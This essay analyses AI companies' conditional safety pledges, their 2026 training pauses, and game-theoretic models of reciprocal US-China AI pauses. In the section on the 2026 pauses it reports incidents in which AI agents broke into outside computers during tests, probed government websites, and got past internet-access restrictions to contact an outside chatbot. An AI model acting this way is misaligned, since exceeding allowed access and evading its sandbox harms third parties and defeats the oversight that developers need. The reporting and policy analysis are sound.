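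Regulators may decide that a company's safety recommendations aren't credible if it won't follow them itself, or that voluntary promises have failed and laws must replace them. Karnofsky thinks both conclusions are largely true. Laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on company policies like Anthropic's, but by his account no government had come close to requiring a pause. Version 3.0 therefore removed a possible model for such a law but did not weaken an existing one.

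In Fearon's terms, Anthropic had tried to tie its hands by staking its reputation. When it abandoned the commitment, it faced hostile headlines and distrust from people who follow AI safety closely, but it still sold shares to the public that autumn. Concern for its reputation can deter a company from breaking a promise only if customers, investors or employees would leave when it did.

The argument continued in October, when Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These decisions are evidence that a company can give up money for safety when a choice arises, but weaker evidence that it would keep a promise made years before. Mowshowitz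 has more hope for stands that companies take on the spot than for stands they promise to take later.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published policies that made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors did. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

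Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because society would gain little if only one developer adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It set no test for making that decision and did not promise to announce it.

| Company | What a competitor must do | Limits on the response |
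|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Admit the risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay safer than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar measures | None stated |
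| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing, since there is no general promise to delay | Publish the reasons for going ahead |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits, but like the others, it lets the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10, most competitors' score 7, and a newcomer releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to 3 and still be safer than the newcomer, as long as it judged that this added little to the risk. If its competitors have similar clauses, a single release could lead every company to loosen its safeguards. Under a reciprocal pledge, each company would normally raise its standards as others raise theirs.

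These clauses also weaken one criticism of version 3.0. A year before Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had told the public that they might loosen their safeguards in response to competition. Anthropic's change was more striking because it had made a stronger commitment than they had.

### Who would stop if everyone stopped?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has come closest to a reciprocal promise. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would prefer slower progress, but that rivals abroad were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if the race were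 only between the two of them.

OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would end a race by letting the leader win, but only if OpenAI agreed that the leader met the conditions on values and safety.

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also lists Google DeepMind as a supporter and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, as an opponent. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down.

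Supporting a slower pace is much weaker than promising to stop. Hassabis's answer is also easy to give, since a condition that includes every company and country may never be met. None of these men named the competitors whose agreement would be enough, or said how he would check that they had stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

While their leaders discussed a general slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to halt some work. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

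| Company | What it halted | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks for the first; the large run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests by outsiders, and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, tests and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
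| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next leading model | At least six weeks |

The training that OpenAI halted in August was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI described the halt in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of an improved Astra.

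Competitors showed little sign of slowing down in response. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broader pause. Release dates are weak evidence, because companies finish most of a model's training well before they announce it. But no competitor said it was stopping because OpenAI had, and Anthropic's August halt followed its own incidents.

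Any harm to OpenAI is also hard to see. It gave up some weeks of training and at least one release, but Axios reported at the end of September that its annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion, up from the $40 billion or more reported in mid-August. The $70 billion figure comes from unnamed sources, and much of the growth may have come from Astra, which OpenAI had released between its two pauses.

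Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting of the four because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He announced in an essay on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in general releases, which would be a different restriction, since a company can train a model without releasing it.

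Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. METR's findings support him. Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so six weeks of progress equaled about 11 weeks at the earlier pace. But research on other models could continue during the delay, and the Indian Express reports that Anthropic had also finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Governments were most willing to halt nuclear tests when they had just completed a series, and Anthropic's delay came at a similar point.

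The company's shares rose 8% after the announcement, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports, citing the Financial Times. They may have risen for other reasons, but a delay that shareholders welcome is weak evidence that a company is willing to make a sacrifice.

### From two weeks to two years

A halt after an incident usually serves the company's own interests. If its agents are breaking into other people's computers, it has to find out why before they do more damage, and customers and investigators will expect it to stop. A company that cared nothing for the wider risk might therefore halt too. Suppose a company willing to make a long and costly pause would halt after an incident 95% of the time, and an unwilling one 80% of the time. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the company was willing should raise that to only 54% after seeing it halt.

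A long pause also sets a company back further than a short one. If a company leads by three months and its rivals keep advancing at the same speed, a two-week halt leaves it with most of its lead, while a year-long halt puts it nine months behind. The gap could be wider, because rivals could use their better models to speed up their research. Customers may wait two weeks for an improved model but are unlikely to wait a year, and losing revenue would leave the company with less to spend on computing power when it resumes.

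A company can also say more easily when a short halt should end. OpenAI could look for the flaw that let an agent reach the internet, fix it and test the repair. A pause to make AI reliably safe might have no clear end, because researchers disagree about what would be enough. Managers would have to defend the pause every month to employees and shareholders who could see competitors moving ahead.

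The pauses do disprove the claim that a leading AI company can never stop important work unless forced to. They also gave OpenAI and Anthropic practice in deciding what to halt and when to restart, which could make a longer pause easier to organise. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it makes an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Amodei has said he may extend the November delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. If he extends it while a competitor is training a stronger model, the delay will be a much better test than any of the halts in 2026.

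## Can AI companies and governments make a pause reciprocal?

Anthropic can extend its training delay past January on its own, but it can't make OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company wait too. During 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies asked several times for a way to slow down together. Most of their requests need a law or an international agreement, but nearly everything the companies have done so far is unilateral.

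### What the companies asked for

According to one critic, Anthropic said in June that it couldn't pause alone. In July, AI company employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed agreement at three levels.

According to the Israeli news site Ynet, in *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* (2026), each company would let independent evaluators work permanently in its offices, with badges, laptops and desks. Leading companies in democratic countries would coordinate how fast they advanced, and a wider international effort would include China. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordinating the pace requires a reciprocal pledge between companies, and including China requires one between governments.

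The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman soon added that pacing did not mean stopping. Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by 2 December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had also kept releasing leading models, including two from Anthropic in November.

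On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he asked Congress for five kinds of rules. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

| Step | Who would take it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Unilateral, with a promise to match |
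| Delay in training the next model | Anthropic | Unilateral |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones | Anthropic | Unilateral |
| Coordinated pace | Leading companies in democracies | Reciprocal |
| Limits on how far AI may surpass people | All leading developers | Reciprocal, unless a law sets them |
| Global pact | Governments | Reciprocal |
| 60- to 90-day version of the wait | Developers at or near the frontier | Law |
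| Official power to block training or release | The American government | Law |

Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and audits, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A law would work like an enforced reciprocal pledge among American companies, because each would know its domestic rivals had to comply too, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

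The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Researchers could still use an older model during the wait, so it would delay the next generation by less than its full length. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. Over a 75-day wait, researchers using the old model do what they could have done in 62.5 days with the new one, so they lose 12.5 days. If the new model doubles their speed, they lose 37.5 days. The delay is therefore longest when the new model would speed up research the most. With Anthropic's 14-day version, the company loses little more than two days in the 20% case.

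None of this is a full pause, which Amodei calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on what competitors do, but its trigger is Anthropic's own opinion, so outsiders can't tell when it should apply.

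### A promise that OpenAI said it would match

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was a small test of whether going first leads others to follow. Anthropic promised in September to admit them whether or not anyone else did, and Altman said within days that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI might have admitted evaluators eventually, but Altman probably wouldn't have promised it that weekend if Anthropic hadn't.

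Keeping the promise has taken longer. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But an outside assessment can be much narrower than the daily work inside a company that Amodei had described.

Altman said in September that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case before any training run likely to make its models much more capable. A safety case explains why it is safe to go ahead with the run and what monitoring it needs. VandeHei and Allen do not mention evaluators working inside OpenAI, and neither does Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, though the company could have let some in without announcing it. By early December, Anthropic's first step had clearly drawn a matching promise from OpenAI, but there was little public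 evidence that OpenAI had acted on it.

Amodei also says one company's restraint can spread through hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. This needs no agreement between companies, but it works best for practices, such as using evaluators, that help a company recruit and don't slow it down much, so it is less suited to a long pause. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages its rivals to go faster too.

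### Losing to China, and rules that suit the largest companies

Trump dismissed the September warnings, saying that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that whoever wins in AI wins. A government that believes this faces a prisoner's dilemma and would stop only under an agreement it could enforce. Trump's argument is a good objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one to a reciprocal pledge, as long as China keeps it.

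In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, told companies that wanted to slow down to do so without asking permission, and said that demanding rules to let them coordinate could look like extortion. In November, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would get rules that they could afford to follow but smaller ones couldn't.

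His September advice amounts to unilateral restraint, so it doesn't help a company that will stop only if its rivals do. Altman partly agreed, saying American companies shouldn't wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules but would need Washington's help to coordinate internationally. The charge of capture is harder to dismiss. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones anybody can download and alter, so a law that spares small companies by leaving those models out would be a less complete safeguard.

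Others suspect the companies would profit from slowing down. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that training costs billions of dollars while most business customers don't use the most advanced models, and that new rules would hit cheaper Chinese and downloadable rivals. If she is right, a joint slowdown would be easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would have less to gain by cheating. But the companies' willingness to slow down would also be weaker evidence that they think AI is dangerous.

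Some politicians think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a law more likely. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unenthusiastic. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him.

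### When stopping is in a country's own interest

The fear of losing to China rests on the assumption that each country does better by racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how bad a disaster would have to be before this stopped being true. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything).

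In the model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing means developing AI with full precautions, so even if both pause, one eventually develops it first and wins. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets a smaller payoff, or nothing if the winner takes all. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both states lose C.

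Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, which gives it

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If a disaster is less bad than that, both states race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if it doesn't, as in the assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. These thresholds are lower if the technology is more uncertain or losing is less painful.

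| Equally capable states | Pauses if its rival does when C is above | Pauses whatever its rival does when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 0.3, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, with the other settings as in the first row. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it has too much to lose from a disaster. The rival takes advantage by racing, since it has little chance of winning any other way.

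Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see a loss of control as a serious danger, which would push them towards a pause. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the founding of government safety institutes, and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and American polls don't measure opinion in Beijing. In the model, both states also have the same view of how bad a disaster would be. If one government fears it much less, the other's fear won't produce a joint pause.

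### How long a pause can last

A state that is willing to stop if its rival stops still needs to be able to detect cheating in time. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long that remains possible in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan imagines two countries that pause when AI can already do the work of machine learning engineers and the leader is six months ahead. The follower has made most of its progress by learning from the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader.

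Both countries keep adding computers during the pause, and in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after a year would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, while one that starts after two years would need 5.7 months. The leader still appears to be as far ahead, but it has less time to respond.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country cheats and is caught in time, both end up racing. If d is the chance of being caught in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2d, which is no better than pausing when d is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

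If inspectors find a breach at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. For that chance to reach 32%, m must be 0.383 / w. Gan assumes that inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The leader therefore needs at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months to respond.

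| Length of pause so far | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of inspections | Value of pausing after that cost | Better than a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 months | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts at least 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. When both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, a joint pause becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. Countries with equal computing power can't reach an agreement at the original cost of inspection, even if one is still six months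 behind, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months.

Gan chose most of these values for illustration, so the dates mean little by themselves. The more robust result is that a pause gets harder to enforce as computing power grows, even if nobody cheats. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time.

A greater danger can make the agreement harder. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart therefore isn't believable, like threats in the game of chicken, and inspections don't deter cheating. By month 6.1, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough for the threat to work, and the agreement is possible from then until month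 10.4.

The same model gives some support for stopping alone. If the leader pauses for 12 months while the follower races, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a 12-month joint pause. But a joint pause can continue without letting the follower overtake, and after 24 months it reduces the chance to 7%. These figures hold only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance is still 79% after a 24-month joint pause.

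Gan also tests a rule much like Amodei's wait, under which researchers have to use a months-old model. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late in the process, when both countries' systems are most dangerous. If that is even roughly right, an American law requiring such a wait would be much safer if China adopted one too.

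### Promising not to abuse a lead

China has a reason to refuse a pause even if it trusts the inspectors, because a pause would leave the United States ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a promise that might make a pause easier to accept. The United States would commit never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. This would limit how a state uses AI systems but still let it build them. Patell and Guest mainly want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first.

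Patell and Guest see two problems with such a promise. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's intentions may also change once it has that much power, or its successors may want something different.

Sunk costs don't help, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm while it builds a lead, so it will accept costs at least as high. Public promises are also weak, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and lose if it broke its promise. But those assets would have to be worth more than what the United States could gain by exploiting its lead.

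The strongest assurance would be AI that is unable to help attack another country, or that refuses to. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and China would have to be sure no other system existed in secret. A model limited to scientific research could still invent weapons.

Reassuring a rival is easier if it is uncertain. Suppose China would take drastic action if it saw more than a 20% chance that the United States would try to crush it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country the power to do so, a 60% chance that the United States will get there first, and an 80% chance that it would then abuse that power. The combined chance is 24%. Lowering the 80% to 60% brings the combined chance down to 18%, which is below the threshold, so even a partly convincing promise of restraint could be enough. Trump's remark that whoever wins in AI wins has the opposite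 effect to such a promise.

### Chips, talks and what each side could trade

Ynet reported that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan a Cold War method for holding back China's technology and preserving American superiority. Governments that are behind have refused limits before, as the Soviet Union did in 1967. If China follows this pattern, the United States will have to offer it something in exchange for a pause or make refusal worse for China.

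American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China could do either. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad. In late November, lawmakers were negotiating to include the bills in a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

The controls may extend the leader's advantage by less time than their supporters hope. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, for example through better security at AI companies, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

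The controls are an awkward bargaining chip because selling China more chips in exchange for a pause would shorten the time China needed to break out of it, making the pause harder to enforce. The United States could reduce this problem by selling chips only for data centres that inspectors could visit. Writing the controls into law would make them harder for a president to trade away, just as weapons became harder to trade away once they gained supporters in Congress. Tracking chips may be more useful than banning their sale, because inspectors can't verify a pause without knowing where the computing power is.

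China has leverage too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need, and it restricted exports of some of them in 2025. Its AI companies also give it leverage. American companies and officials cite them as a reason not to stop, so a Chinese offer to pause would be very valuable to the US government.

The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Beijing's statement used a plainer name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A channel for incidents could prevent a false alarm from ending a future pause, but discussing accidents does not limit what either country builds.

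### What a working pledge would look like

If a reciprocal pledge is working, one party's restraint should depend on another's. The halts of 2026 don't show this, because the companies' own incidents explain most of them. Better evidence would be a company that waited because a named competitor was waiting, even though it had suffered no incident and had a valuable model ready to train.

The 14-day wait offers an early opportunity for reciprocity. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted it and Anthropic then moved to 30 days, each company would be responding to the other by accepting a slightly stricter limit. It would be less encouraging if they all stayed at 14 days, because a wait that short demands little of them. If nobody followed, Anthropic might drop its wait, which would suggest that its restraint was conditional but would leave everyone moving faster.

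Evaluators could supply stronger evidence if they worked inside several companies at once. They could check whether a company had moved its chips from training to safety research or to serving customers, and publish findings the company would rather keep quiet. A pledge would be especially convincing if, after evaluators reported a breach, the other companies responded in proportion, the offender corrected the breach, and all of them returned to the agreed limit.

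The first signs of reciprocity between Washington and Beijing would probably be modest, such as advance notice of large training runs or a shared count of the biggest data centres. Gan's model suggests watching whether inspections keep up as computing power grows. An agreement that moved from annual to monthly inspections would be more likely to last than one whose terms stayed the same.
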